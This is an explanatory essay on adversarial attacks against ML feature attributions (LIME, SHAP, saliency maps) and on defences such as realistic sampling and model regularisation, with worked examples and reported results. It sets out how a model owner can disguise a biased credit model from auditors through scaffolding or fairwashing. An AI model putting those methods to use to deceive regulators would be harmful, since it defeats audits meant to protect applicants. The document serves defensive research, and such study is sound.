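# Defending explanations against attack: repairing the explanation method or regularising the model

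## What is an attack on an explanation, and where can a defence act?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each input feature contributed to it. Auditors and developers use these scores because nobody can read the reasons for a decision from the parameters of a large neural network. Suppose a lender's model rejects people by race, but the lender has arranged for a standard attribution tool to give income the highest score instead. A regulator runs the tool on a few rejections, sees income at the top each time, and approves the model.

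Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a case close to this lender's. On the German Credit data, which describe about 1,000 loan applicants, they wrote a classifier that decides on gender alone, then wrapped it in a second model so that attribution tools would pick up a harmless feature, the loan rate as a percentage of income. They did much the same with race in COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants from one Florida county, using made-up features as the decoy. They reported that off-the-shelf versions of two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, did not identify the sensitive feature as important.

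An explanation attack is any deliberate change to the input, the data or the model that makes an explanation misleading. Some researchers defend against such attacks by repairing the tool that computes the explanation, for instance so that it queries the model on more realistic data. Others retrain the model so that its explanations are harder to change. Both approaches are called defences, but they may not address the same attack.

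### How the attribution methods work

In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) write the model as f and the explanation as g(f, x). The input x has d features, f(x) is the model's output (say, its score for one class), and g(f, x) is a list of d scores, one per feature. Explanation methods differ in how they compute g.

The simplest choice is the gradient, g(f, x) = ∇f(x), the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. A large value means a tiny change in that feature would change the output a lot. For a linear model, the gradient captures everything because the slope is the same everywhere. In a deep network, the slope varies sharply from input to input, and a heat map of the gradient over an image (a saliency map) tends to be a scatter of bright pixels (Noppel, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence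 in Adversarial Environments*).

Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline b, such as an all-black image, to the input:

g(f, x) = (x − b) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(b + α(x − b)) dα

The scores then sum to f(x) − f(b), which the plain gradient does not guarantee. For example, the one-feature model f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 3 the gradient is zero, even though the feature has raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients with baseline b = 0 gives the feature a score of 1, which matches that increase.

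GradCAM applies to networks that begin with convolutional layers. These layers turn an image into a stack of smaller maps, each of which records where some visual pattern occurs. Let aₖ be the k-th map, and let wₖ be the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all its positions. GradCAM computes the weighted sum Σₖ wₖaₖ and stretches it to the size of the image. The result is coarse and smooth, and it depends on the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" highlights the dog and the map for "tabby cat" highlights the cat.

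All three are gradient-based explainers, which need access to the inside of the model. LIME and SHAP are perturbation-based explainers: they query the model on altered copies of the input and need to see only the answers. LIME makes a set of altered copies z (Noppel puts the default at about 2,000 queries), asks the model for its output on each, and fits a simple linear model h to the answers by minimising

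Σ π(z) [f(z) − h(z)]² + Ω(h)

The weight π(z) is larger for copies close to x, and Ω(h) penalises a linear model with many non-zero coefficients. The coefficients of h are the explanation. For an image, LIME cuts the picture into patches, then makes each copy by greying out some of the patches. For tabular data, it makes the copies by adding random noise to the feature values.

SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value, a quantity from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values and a reference dataset supplies the rest. A feature's Shapley value is the change in v when that feature joins the set, averaged over every order in which the features could join. Suppose a credit model uses income and debt, with v = 0.4 when neither is known, 0.6 with income alone, 0.3 with debt alone and 0.7 with both. Income raises v by 0.2 if it joins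 first and by 0.4 if it joins second, so it scores 0.3. Debt lowers v by 0.1 if it joins first and raises it by 0.1 if it joins second, so it scores zero even though the model uses it. With many features there are too many sets to try, so Kernel SHAP, the version that Slack and colleagues attacked, estimates the scores with the same kind of weighted linear fit as LIME.

Each of those v's depends on the reference data and on how SHAP fills in the missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the main options. Filling them in with reference values, regardless of the known features, is easy but can produce combinations that no real applicant has. Such points are off-manifold, meaning outside the region where real data occur. Filling them in conditionally on the known features keeps the queries realistic, but the conditional values are much harder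 to estimate. In general, the two options give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent.

Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. If methods disagree this much without any interference, an attack has to be defined by comparing a method's output with its output before someone interfered, rather than with a single true explanation.

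### What an attack has to achieve

An ordinary adversarial example is a small change from x to x′ that makes the prediction wrong, f(x) ≠ f(x′). An attack on the explanation leaves the prediction alone:

g(f, x) ≠ g(f, x′) while f(x) ≈ f(x′)

In Baniecki and Biecek's illustration, someone alters a photograph of a dog so slightly that no viewer would notice. The model still classifies it as a dog, but the heat map changes drastically. When the attacker changes the model instead of the input, the condition becomes g(f, x) ≠ g(f′, x) while f(x) ≈ f′(x) on all the data the model will process in use. Both are prediction-preserving attacks, so an auditor who checks only accuracy finds nothing wrong.

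*SoK*, a 2024 systematisation of these attacks by Noppel and Wressnegger, sorts them by what the attacker does to the prediction and to the explanation. An attacker may instead change the prediction and preserve the explanation, so that a misclassified input has an innocent-looking heat map, or may change both. The attacker may also aim for one particular explanation or for any explanation far from the original. These are different optimisation problems, and a defence that blocks one may not block the others.

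How much an explanation must change for an attack to succeed depends partly on the people who use it. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, 2021) extends the idea of an adversarial example to settings where a person sees the input, output and explanation together. According to the paper, the right attack strategy depends on the type of problem, the user's expertise and the purpose of the explanation. Baniecki and Biecek describe a study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 crowdworkers gave 3,500 answers on whether a model had judged the sentiment of a film review correctly, and manipulated explanations deceived many of them. Most experiments, however, don't involve people. They measure the distance between two lists of scores and leave readers to judge whether it would have misled anyone.

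### Who can attack, and with what

The possible attackers differ mainly in what they can reach.

| Attacker | Controls | Typical move |
|---|---|---|
| A user, or someone who intercepts the input | x | Adds a change too small to notice that shifts the scores |
| The model's owner or supplier | f | Fine-tunes or wraps the model so that its explanations look harmless |
| Someone with access to the training data | f, indirectly | Plants examples that teach the model to produce misleading explanations |
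| Someone who supplies the explainer's reference data | The data that g draws on | Picks or alters rows so that a sensitive feature looks minor |

The user is the most constrained attacker. In a typical experiment, they can change each pixel by at most some small ε, and they often need to know the model to compute its gradients, although black-box attacks exist.

The model's owner can do far more. The lender in Slack and colleagues' scaffolding attack, for example, owns a model that applies the biased rule to real inputs and a harmless rule to inputs it classifies as an explainer's queries. In a scheme that Noppel describes, an owner who also runs the explanation tool trains a set of unbiased stand-in models and, for each decision, gives the explanation of a stand-in that agrees with the biased model, so the regulator never sees g(f, x). Baniecki and Biecek report experiments by Le Merrer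 and Trédan on a similar remote service, in which a user needed impractically many queries to detect the deception.

Poisoning the training data looks like the hardest route so far, at least for an attacker who cannot touch the training process. Noppel recounts a master's thesis from the same group that tried it by optimising each training batch separately for around 100 steps. The attack worked in some settings, but a different model of graphics card or a different order of batches was enough to prevent it. Poisoning works better when the attacker also controls the input. In a backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger, such as a sticker in the corner of an image, which changes the explanation.

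The reference data are easy to overlook because an attack on them leaves the model and the input unchanged. Baniecki and Biecek used a genetic algorithm to alter the dataset from which SHAP estimates its scores. Laberge and colleagues later picked a biased sample of the reference data but kept its distribution close to the original, so that a check on the sample would reveal little.

### Two places to put a defence

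The expression g(f, x) has three parts, so in principle a defender could also work on x. Noppel and Wressnegger list input validation among the possible defences. Detecting attacks on explanations this way is difficult because the altered input is designed to look normal and the model still gives the expected prediction. Input validation also can't stop an attack by the owner, whose inputs are genuine. Most work on defences has focused on g and f.

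Method repair changes g and leaves the deployed model as it is. The defender may draw the explainer's queries from a more realistic distribution, discard queries that look abnormal, or average several explanation methods so that fooling one of them is not enough. Model regularisation changes f. The developer alters the training or the architecture so that explanations change less when the input changes. Baniecki and Biecek call it an "open debate" whether patching explanation methods or improving models is more effective. For patching, they cite Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2021), who compute SHAP from data near the input, and Blesch and colleagues (2023), who fill in missing features with synthetic values, known as knockoffs, that respect the dependence between features. For improving models, they cite Chen and colleagues (2019), who train networks so that Integrated Gradients changes little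 when the input changes slightly, and Wicker and colleagues (2023), who seek a proof that no misleading explanation exists within a given set of inputs or model weights.

The debate is slightly odd because the four works address different attacks. The two on patching the explanation method address the scaffolding attack, while the two on regularising the model address changes to the input or to the weights. Defenders also can't always choose between the two approaches. An auditor who can only query a lender's model can change the explanation method g but cannot retrain the model f, whereas the developer of a medical imaging network can do both.

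### Robust, stable and faithful

Part of the confusion comes from the word "robust". Noppel and Wressnegger found that "attributional robustness" refers to one requirement in work by Wang and colleagues and a different one in work by Ivankay and colleagues. Three properties need separate names.

A model has robust predictions if small changes to the input do not change its answer. This property concerns f alone.

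An explanation is stable if it stays nearly the same under small changes to the input. One common formal version requires the distance between g(f, x) and g(f, x′) to be at most ε whenever x′ lies within δ of x and the model predicts the same class for both. The classes must match because "why is this a dog?" and "why is this a cat?" are different questions and may deserve different answers. A stricter version requires the distance between the explanations to be at most K times the distance between the inputs, for some constant K. This implies the first version with ε = Kδ, and also makes the distance between the explanations shrink to zero as the inputs get closer together.

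Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. It involves both f and g, and comparing one explanation with another cannot establish it.

Robust predictions, stable explanations and faithful explanations can each occur without the others. A linear credit model has the same gradient for every applicant, so its gradient explanation is perfectly stable and also faithful, yet an applicant just above the threshold can lose the loan over a trivial change in income. For the function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), the sine term never moves the output by more than 0.01, so predictions are about as robust as those of a straight line. Its gradient gives the local slope exactly but is unstable, swinging between −9 and 11 over tiny distances. A tool that returns the same scores for every input is perfectly stable, whatever the model does. Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss this case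 as "not useful in practice", but it shows that a defender can always make explanations more stable by making them less informative.

The lender's regulator needs faithfulness most, but it is the hardest of the three to measure. Measuring stability requires only a distance and a set of nearby inputs, whereas Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have disagreed about which attribution method is most faithful.

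## Why do explanations break: the method or the model?

Researchers who repair explanation methods and researchers who retrain models tend to have different attacks in mind. Slack and colleagues fooled LIME and SHAP by exploiting the unusual inputs on which these tools query a model, which suggests that the tools need fixing. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) and *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) show that tiny changes to an image can alter its saliency map, and both trace the weakness to the shape of the function that the network computes. Each diagnosis fits the attack it was based on, but neither quite fits the case where an owner retrains a model in order to change its explanations.

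### Queries that look nothing like real data

An explainer's queries are often easy to tell apart from real data. LIME's random noise can turn a 0 or 1 into 0.63, and SHAP's filled-in values can produce a combination that no real person has. When Slack and colleagues reduced the COMPAS data and LIME's altered copies to two dimensions, the copies were still distributed quite differently from the real defendants.

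The scaffolding attack uses this difference as a switch. The attacker starts with a biased rule f, a harmless rule ψ and a sample of real records, and then takes four steps:

1. Make altered copies of the real records in the way LIME or SHAP would.
2. Label the real records "real" and the copies "query". (A copy that happens to match a real record counts as real.)
3. Train a classifier to tell them apart. Slack and colleagues used a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, in this case 100.
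4. Deploy a combined model e that runs every input through this detector first:

e(x) = f(x) if the detector labels x "real", and e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

The regulator's tool computes its scores almost entirely from altered copies, so it mostly gets answers from the harmless rule.

Besides COMPAS and German Credit, Slack and colleagues used Communities and Crime, a dataset of 1,994 American communities in which the sensitive feature is the percentage of white residents. In all three datasets, f used only the sensitive feature. On COMPAS and Communities and Crime, ψ used either one or two made-up decoy features. When there were two, ψ predicted 1 if exactly one of them was 1. On German Credit, the decoy was the loan rate.

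| Dataset | LIME, one decoy | SHAP, one decoy | SHAP, two decoys | Agreement between the SHAP scaffold and f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | not tested | 80% |

The first three columns of figures show the share of held-out records on which the attack pushed the sensitive feature out of first place. The last column shows the share on which the combined model made the same prediction as the biased rule.

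LIME was slightly more vulnerable than SHAP overall, especially with two decoys, although both tools failed completely on Communities and Crime with one decoy. The scaffolds built against LIME fooled it in almost every case and still reproduced the biased rule on 100% of held-out records. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between a given prediction and the average prediction. Slack and colleagues think this requirement spreads the credit over several features when no single feature accounts for the difference.

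The combined model can disagree with f on a real record only if the detector has mistaken that record for a query. The agreement figures for Communities and Crime therefore imply that at least a quarter of the real records got the harmless rule, and probably more, since the two rules will sometimes agree by chance. An owner who fools SHAP this way hides the bias partly by applying the biased rule to fewer real records.

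Slack and colleagues tested how good the detector has to be by varying its quality on COMPAS. They measured quality by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector catches most queries and raises few false alarms. With a poor detector, both LIME and SHAP correctly ranked race first. The attack on LIME needed a fairly accurate detector, but LIME was very vulnerable once the F1 score passed 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45 and improved gradually as the score rose, but only a very accurate detector hid race completely.

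Changing the tool's settings did not help the auditor. The attack worked equally well when Slack and colleagues changed how steeply LIME discounts distant copies, and when SHAP used 5 or 15 reference clusters instead of the 10 the attacker had assumed. Switching tools helped more, because scaffolds built against LIME failed against SHAP, though those built against SHAP had some effect on LIME.

In a follow-up, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) blamed what they called the heuristic way LIME and SHAP choose their altered copies. The detector results support this. The attack depends on telling the tool's queries from real data, so a tool whose queries looked like real data ought to defeat it without any change to the model.

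SHAP arguably did not make a mistake, because the combined model does use the decoy on the inputs where SHAP queried it, and SHAP's scores reflected that. I still think the method is at fault, because the definition of its score gives weight to inputs that no lender will ever receive. Since the fault is in what the score measures, more computing power or a better estimate of the same quantity would not remove it.

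### Small steps across a kink

Ghorbani and colleagues leave the model alone and change the image. They look for a change δ that solves

maximise D(g(f, x), g(f, x + δ)), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i and an unchanged predicted label

Here D measures how far the explanation has moved, and its form depends on the attack. The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the k pixels that originally ranked highest, the mass-centre attack shifts the heat map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack raises the scores inside a region that the attacker picks. The algorithm takes 300 small steps, each in a direction that increases D, and limits each pixel's total change to ε. It then returns the most successful image from these steps that still has its original label.

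They tried this on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They attacked the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the class score back through the layers by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. In one example the network still classifies the image as a trailer truck, but the bright part of the heat map has moved to a cloud above the truck. Both the top-k and the mass-centre attack worked far better than random noise. Integrated Gradients was the most resistant of the three methods.

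Even randomly signed noise with ε = 8 (presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255) left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after it was added. This suggests that these maps are unreliable even when nobody is attacking them. But the overlap measure is harsh. Ghorbani and colleagues report that the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps, so a low overlap doesn't by itself mean that a person looking at the two maps would draw different conclusions.

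Dombrowski and colleagues went further and made the explanation match a picture of their choice. Given a target map t, they used gradient descent to find an altered image x′ that minimises

‖g(f, x′) − t‖² + γ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term pulls the explanation towards the target. The second keeps all of the network's outputs close to their original values, which is a stronger requirement than keeping the label the same. γ sets the balance between the two terms. The loss does not limit how much the image changes, so the researchers compared the original and altered images afterwards and found them very similar.

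They ran the attack on 100 random ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, using the network VGG-16. The target for each image was the explanation of a different image, so a photograph of a dog could end up with the heat map of a cat. The classification stayed the same in all the examples, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001. They got comparable results on three other networks and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images. They also used an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated" as a target map.

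An explanation can change a lot while the output hardly changes because of the shape of the function the network computes. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built from ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces that join at kinks. The gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the kinks.

The smallest useful example has two features:

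f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (1.00, 0.99) the first feature is larger, so the output is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01) the second feature is larger, so the output is 1.01 and the gradient is (0, 1). The output has changed by only 0.01, but all the credit in the explanation has moved from the first feature to the second. An attacker who can change both features can cause the same shift without changing the output. At (0.99, 1.00) the output is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1).

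Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. All the inputs with a given output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Moving an input along the surface keeps the output fixed, but the gradient changes direction quickly where the surface bends sharply. In the example, the inputs with output 1 form two straight edges that meet at a right angle at (1, 1), and the attacker moves the input past this corner from one edge to the other. The paper uses the sharpness of the surface's bends to derive a bound on how much the explanation can change.

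The kinks also cause a practical problem for the attacker. Adjusting the image by gradient descent requires the derivative of the explanation with respect to the pixels, which for the plain gradient means the second derivative of the output. In a ReLU network that derivative is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where it is undefined, so it gives no direction for changing the image. Both groups got round this by replacing ReLU with softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner. They found the altered image on the softplus network and then checked that it also fooled the original one.

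Ghorbani and colleagues give a more general account in terms of the input Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. For a small change δ in a smooth network,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

A linear model has zero input curvature (H = 0), so its gradient is the same at every input. The larger the entries of H, the more a small change to the input can alter the gradient.

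They also argue that explanations are easier to attack when inputs have more dimensions. In a one-layer model f(x) = q(w·x), where q is some curved function, if the attacker moves every feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to ε Σ|wᵢ|. When w has length 1 and its d entries are equal in size, Σ|wᵢ| is √d. This is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Consistent with this argument, their CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than their ImageNet images.

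The toy model can't demonstrate either part of the attack, though, because both require a deeper network. Every entry of its gradient grows or shrinks by the same factor, so the explanation is unchanged after the rescaling that Ghorbani and colleagues apply to all their maps. The toy model's gradient also changes fastest in the same direction as its output. In deeper networks, different features can gain and lose importance, and the direction that most changes the explanation can be almost perpendicular to the one that most changes the prediction.

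Ghorbani and colleagues think the model is at fault. They write that the saliency method correctly measures the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and that it is "doing what it is supposed to do". On this view the network itself is erratic, and the obvious remedy is to train a more stable one, which they suggest doing by constraining how non-linear it can become.

The max example gives some reason to doubt this. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) does not help, because the straight path from the baseline stays on one side of the kink, and its scores go from (1.00, 0) at the first point to (0, 1.01) at the second. Shapley values with the same baseline hardly change for the same function and move, going from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.50, 0.51). The gradient depends only on which feature is larger, whereas a Shapley value depends on what happens when a feature is removed,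 and removing either of two nearly equal features makes almost no difference to their maximum.

Whether max(x₁, x₂) is an erratic function therefore depends on what somebody wants to know about it. The Shapley values are stable, but to compute them, a tool has to query the model at (1.00, 0) and (0, 0.99). If real data always have x₁ close to x₂, those are the sort of unrealistic inputs that a scaffolding attack can detect. So SHAP is safer against someone who can only nudge the input, but not safer in general.

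In "Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame", Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's geometry, but the remedy they tested smooths only the copy of the network used to compute the explanation and leaves the deployed model unchanged. Blaming the model therefore doesn't commit anyone to retraining it.

### When the owner retrains the model

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, give the attacker control of the weights. They take a trained network and train it a little further on the loss

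(classification loss) + λ · (explanation penalty)

The penalty depends on the deception. To make every heat map highlight the border of the picture, the penalty measures the distance between the map and a mask of the border. To swap the explanations of two classes, it measures the distance between the new map for "African elephant" and the old map for "firetruck", and vice versa. Both the inputs and the explainer's queries remain genuine.

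The border attack on GradCAM succeeded for 89% of 10,000 ImageNet validation images with VGG19, 97% with ResNet50 and 82% with DenseNet121, by thresholds that Heo and colleagues set themselves. It lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points. Swapping the classes was harder. It worked for about 95% of test images on VGG19 when Heo and colleagues attacked layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, but almost never on DenseNet121.

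Heo and colleagues tested on one of their models whether retraining had changed which pixels the network relied on or only its heat maps. They disturbed pixels step by step, starting with the most important, and tracked how quickly the prediction deteriorated. When they took the order from the original heat maps, the predictions of the original and retrained networks deteriorated almost identically. When they took it from the new heat maps, the damage was smaller than with a random order. The retrained network still relied on much the same pixels as before, but its heat maps now highlighted different ones.

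They also attacked a ResNet50 that had gone through adversarial training, which uses correctly labelled inputs altered to cause wrong predictions. The border attack worked even though they continued the adversarial training during it, and accuracy on both ordinary and attacked images stayed roughly the same. They tested only one network this way and showed its maps without giving a success rate. Still, the result is direct evidence that a model's owner can deliberately give it both robust predictions and bad explanations.

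The explanations broke because the network was altered, but the original network had no particular flaw that made the attack possible. Heo and colleagues suggest that decision boundaries with very different gradients can classify the same data about equally well, so a model's owner can pick the boundary that gives the most favourable explanation. The choice of explanation method mattered too. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was much harder to manipulate. Its maps looked convincingly wrong only after the network lost around 10% of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose true label is among the network's five highest-ranked predictions).

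Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain where the owner's freedom comes from. Real data usually vary in far fewer directions than there are features. Almost any random grid of pixels is noise, for example, and photographs occupy only a thin sheet (a manifold) within the space of all possible grids. Training tests the model only on that sheet, so it determines how the output changes along the sheet but not how it changes in directions that lead off it. A gradient has one entry for every feature, so most of it may describe changes in directions in which the data never vary.

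They illustrate this with a bank that scores applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights (0.9, 0.1). Anyone who looks at the gradient sees the discrimination at once. The bank now adds a third feature, taxes paid, which in this example is always exactly 0.4 times income. For every real applicant,

0.4 · income − taxes = 0

so the bank can add any multiple of the left-hand side to the score without changing a single decision. If it adds 1,000 times that quantity, the weights on gender, income and taxes become (0.9, 400.1, −1000), and gender looks negligible. It doesn't need such a suspicious number, either. A multiple of 5 gives (0.9, 2.1, −5), which already puts gender last.

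This example is a problem for blaming the model's geometry. Before the final step that turns the score into a probability, the bank's model is linear. Its Hessian is zero, so changing an input cannot change its explanation. The model is perfect by any measure of curvature or stability, yet its explanation is misleading for everyone. However, the example assumes that taxes follow income exactly, which would not be true of real tax records, and Anders and colleagues call it oversimplified.

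They prove a general version for curved manifolds. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D features, and scale the gradients and the target explanation so that all entries lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then for any model and any target, another model exists that gives the same outputs on the manifold and whose gradient has a mean squared difference from the target of at most d/D. If the data vary in 30 directions out of 3,000, this bound is 0.01. The proof holds the d gradient entries along the manifold fixed and sets the other D − d to match the target.

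The theorem guarantees that such a model exists but doesn't provide a way to find one, so Anders and colleagues also trained some. They used almost the same loss as Dombrowski and colleagues, but applied gradient descent to the weights instead of the image. On three image datasets, including CIFAR-10, the manipulated networks produced heat maps in the shape of the number 42, with a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8 (1 is a perfect match). Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. The manipulation also worked on test images, and a single network produced misleading heat maps with the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

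By Anders and colleagues' account, the method is partly at fault. The plain gradient is computed without unrealistic inputs, but its scores still depend on how the model would behave on them. LIME and SHAP share this weakness. The scaffolding attack exploits it by controlling the model's outputs away from the data, and the manipulation that Anders and colleagues describe does so by controlling the model's slopes. Even an honest developer's gradients contain a large part that training did not determine, which they describe as essentially random. Their defence repairs the method by discarding the part of the gradient that points off the data manifold.

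Some attacks combine an owner's control of the weights with a small change to the input. The 2021 follow-up by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues concerns counterfactual explanations, which show a rejected applicant a nearby set of feature values that the model would have accepted. Many tools find these by gradient descent from the applicant's own record, and a slightly different starting point can lead to a different result. The attackers trained a model on the Communities and Crime dataset for which one widely used tool found counterfactuals at about the same distance for the protected and the unprotected group (35.7 and 35.3 on the paper's measure). An auditor who looked only at these unaltered records would see equal treatment. When the attackers added a small fixed change to the unprotected group's records, the distance for that group fell to 1.8.

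The later paper *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) proposes three ways of training a less curved network, as defences against changes to the input but not to the model. That restriction makes sense because this kind of training is meant for cases where the developer wants stable explanations and the attacker can't change the finished network. In the scaffolding attack, the attacker is the lender, who trains the model.

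## Does more realistic sampling expose a model that hides its bias?

An auditor who cannot retrain a lender's model can still choose which inputs to send it. If those inputs look like real loan applications, the detector in the scaffolding attack should pass them to the biased rule, and an ordinary attribution tool should find the bias. Most defences of this kind use a generator, a second model that learns the distribution of the real data and produces new records from it.

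Realistic queries exposed the biased rule on nearly every record in some experiments and never did in others. The result depends a lot on whether the attacker trained the detector on the same kind of queries the auditor sends.

### How many queries have to get past the detector

Suppose a model has two yes-or-no features, a sensitive one s and a harmless one h. The biased rule returns s and the harmless rule returns h. In the auditor's queries the two features are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. The detector flags a share q of the queries, whatever their values of s and h. For any combination of values, the model's average answer is

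(1 − q)s + qh

A linear fit recovers these numbers as its weights, so the sensitive feature gets 1 − q and the harmless one gets q.

With q = 0.95 the weights are 0.05 and 0.95, and the bias is well hidden. Suppose better sampling cuts q to 0.55. The sensitive feature's weight rises ninefold to 0.45, but the harmless feature still ranks first with 0.55. At q = 0.30 the weights are 0.70 and 0.30, and the sensitive feature finally leads. It ranks first only when q is below 0.5, so an auditor who looks only at the top feature gets nothing from a large improvement that stops short of that point. An auditor who reads the scores themselves would already be suspicious at 0.45. (LIME counts nearby copies more heavily, so for LIME q should be a weighted share.)

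The detector also flags some real records by mistake. Let r be the share of real records it flags. If the queries had exactly the same distribution as the real records, q would equal r for every detector. The lender would then have to give the harmless rule to more than half of its real applicants to push the sensitive feature out of first place.

Real generators are imperfect, so an attacker can still partly distinguish queries from real applicants. The gap q − r can reach but not exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of queries and real applicants, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of inputs. If that distance is 0.2, a detector that flags more than half of the queries must also flag more than 30% of the real applicants. Better sampling therefore forces the lender to choose between hiding the bias and acting on it, though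 a lender who discriminates against fewer people may still pass the audit.

### A generator inside LIME

Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, replaced LIME's random noise with a conditional tabular GAN, or CTGAN. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator tries to tell these from real ones. The discriminator therefore has nearly the same job as the lender's detector, but it works for the auditor. CTGAN-LIME explains a prediction in four steps:

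1. Train the generator and the discriminator on real records.
2. Give the generator random noise together with the categorical values of the record to be explained, so that the artificial records resemble it.
3. Drop every artificial record that the discriminator scores below a threshold.
4. Query the model on the remaining records and fit LIME's linear model to the answers.

If the generator followed the second step exactly, every query would share the applicant's own gender, and the linear fit could not estimate gender's effect. But the method did detect the use of race on COMPAS, where race is a categorical feature, so the generator presumably follows the step only loosely.

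Saito and colleagues tested two attackers. One trained its detector on ordinary LIME queries, as in the original attack. The other had access to the auditor's generator and trained its detector on records it produced. The table shows how often the explanation ranked the sensitive feature first.

| Dataset | Plain LIME | CTGAN-LIME, attacker prepared for plain LIME | CTGAN-LIME, attacker has the generator |
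|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 99.94% | 84.33% |
| German Credit | 0% | 60.80% | 28.80% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 7.01% | 6.21% |

On COMPAS the defence worked well even against the second attacker, but on German Credit that attacker cut the detection rate by more than half. Looking further down the feature rankings didn't help much on German Credit. Against the first attacker, the defence placed gender among the top five of nine features in 67.6% of explanations, compared with 65.6% for plain LIME and 56% expected from a random ordering.

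Communities and Crime shows the opposite pattern. The percentage of white residents rarely ranked first, but it was among the top ten of 100 features in 84% of explanations, compared with 9% for plain LIME. An auditor who read the top ten would usually have found it. Most of the increase came from the discriminator's filter, since the figure without it was 31%. When the attacker had the generator, the filter raised the top-ten figure from 11% to 83%. Saito and colleagues say that this attacker had the generator but do not mention the filter, so part of this gain may come from a step that the attacker did not copy.

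To check whether the new queries made explanations worse in general, they also measured how often the model gives the same prediction to other records that match on the features named in the explanation. This rate rose by about two points on COMPAS and three on German Credit, and fell by about two on Communities and Crime. They report no training time for the generator.

### When the attacker trains on the auditor's queries

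Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better Sampling in Explanation Methods Can Prevent Dieselgate-like Deception*, ran a larger comparison. (The title refers to diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and behaved better during it.) They tested three generators:

- MCD-VAE compresses a record into a short code and then decodes it many times, switching off random parts of the decoder each time. This gives a cloud of variations on the original record.
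- rbfDataGen describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters and draws new records from them. It cannot produce records close to a chosen one.
- TreeEnsemble builds a forest of random decision trees. To make a record, it follows a path down one tree and sets the features that it meets on the way, then draws the others from the real records that ended up at the same leaf.

They called the modified tools gLIME and gSHAP. gLIME sends the generated records to the model as they are. gSHAP has a harder job, because it has to keep some of the applicant's features. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja give the example of a large house whose price SHAP hides. Ordinary SHAP may fill in a low price from somewhere else in the data. gSHAP draws the replacement values from records generated near the house in question, most of which are also large and expensive. (With rbfDataGen, and in one version of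 TreeEnsemble, it has to draw them from the whole dataset.)

They also tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values without SHAP's linear fit. IME takes a random real record, overwrites a random set of its features with the applicant's values, and measures how the model's output changes when one more feature is overwritten. It repeats this many times for each feature and averages the changes.

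Realistic attackers also improve, so Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja gave them the same generators. The next table shows the share of explanations that put the sensitive feature first. In these tests, the attackers used one decoy feature and trained their detector on the same type of sampling that the auditor used. The modified tools use TreeEnsemble, which the paper rates as the best generator overall.

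| Dataset | LIME | gLIME | SHAP | gSHAP | IME | gIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0% | 100% | 43% | 20% | 77% | 75% |
| German Credit | 0% | 92% | 10% | 0% | 67% | 64% |
| Communities and Crime | 0% | 0% | 18% | 0% | 7.5% | 0% |

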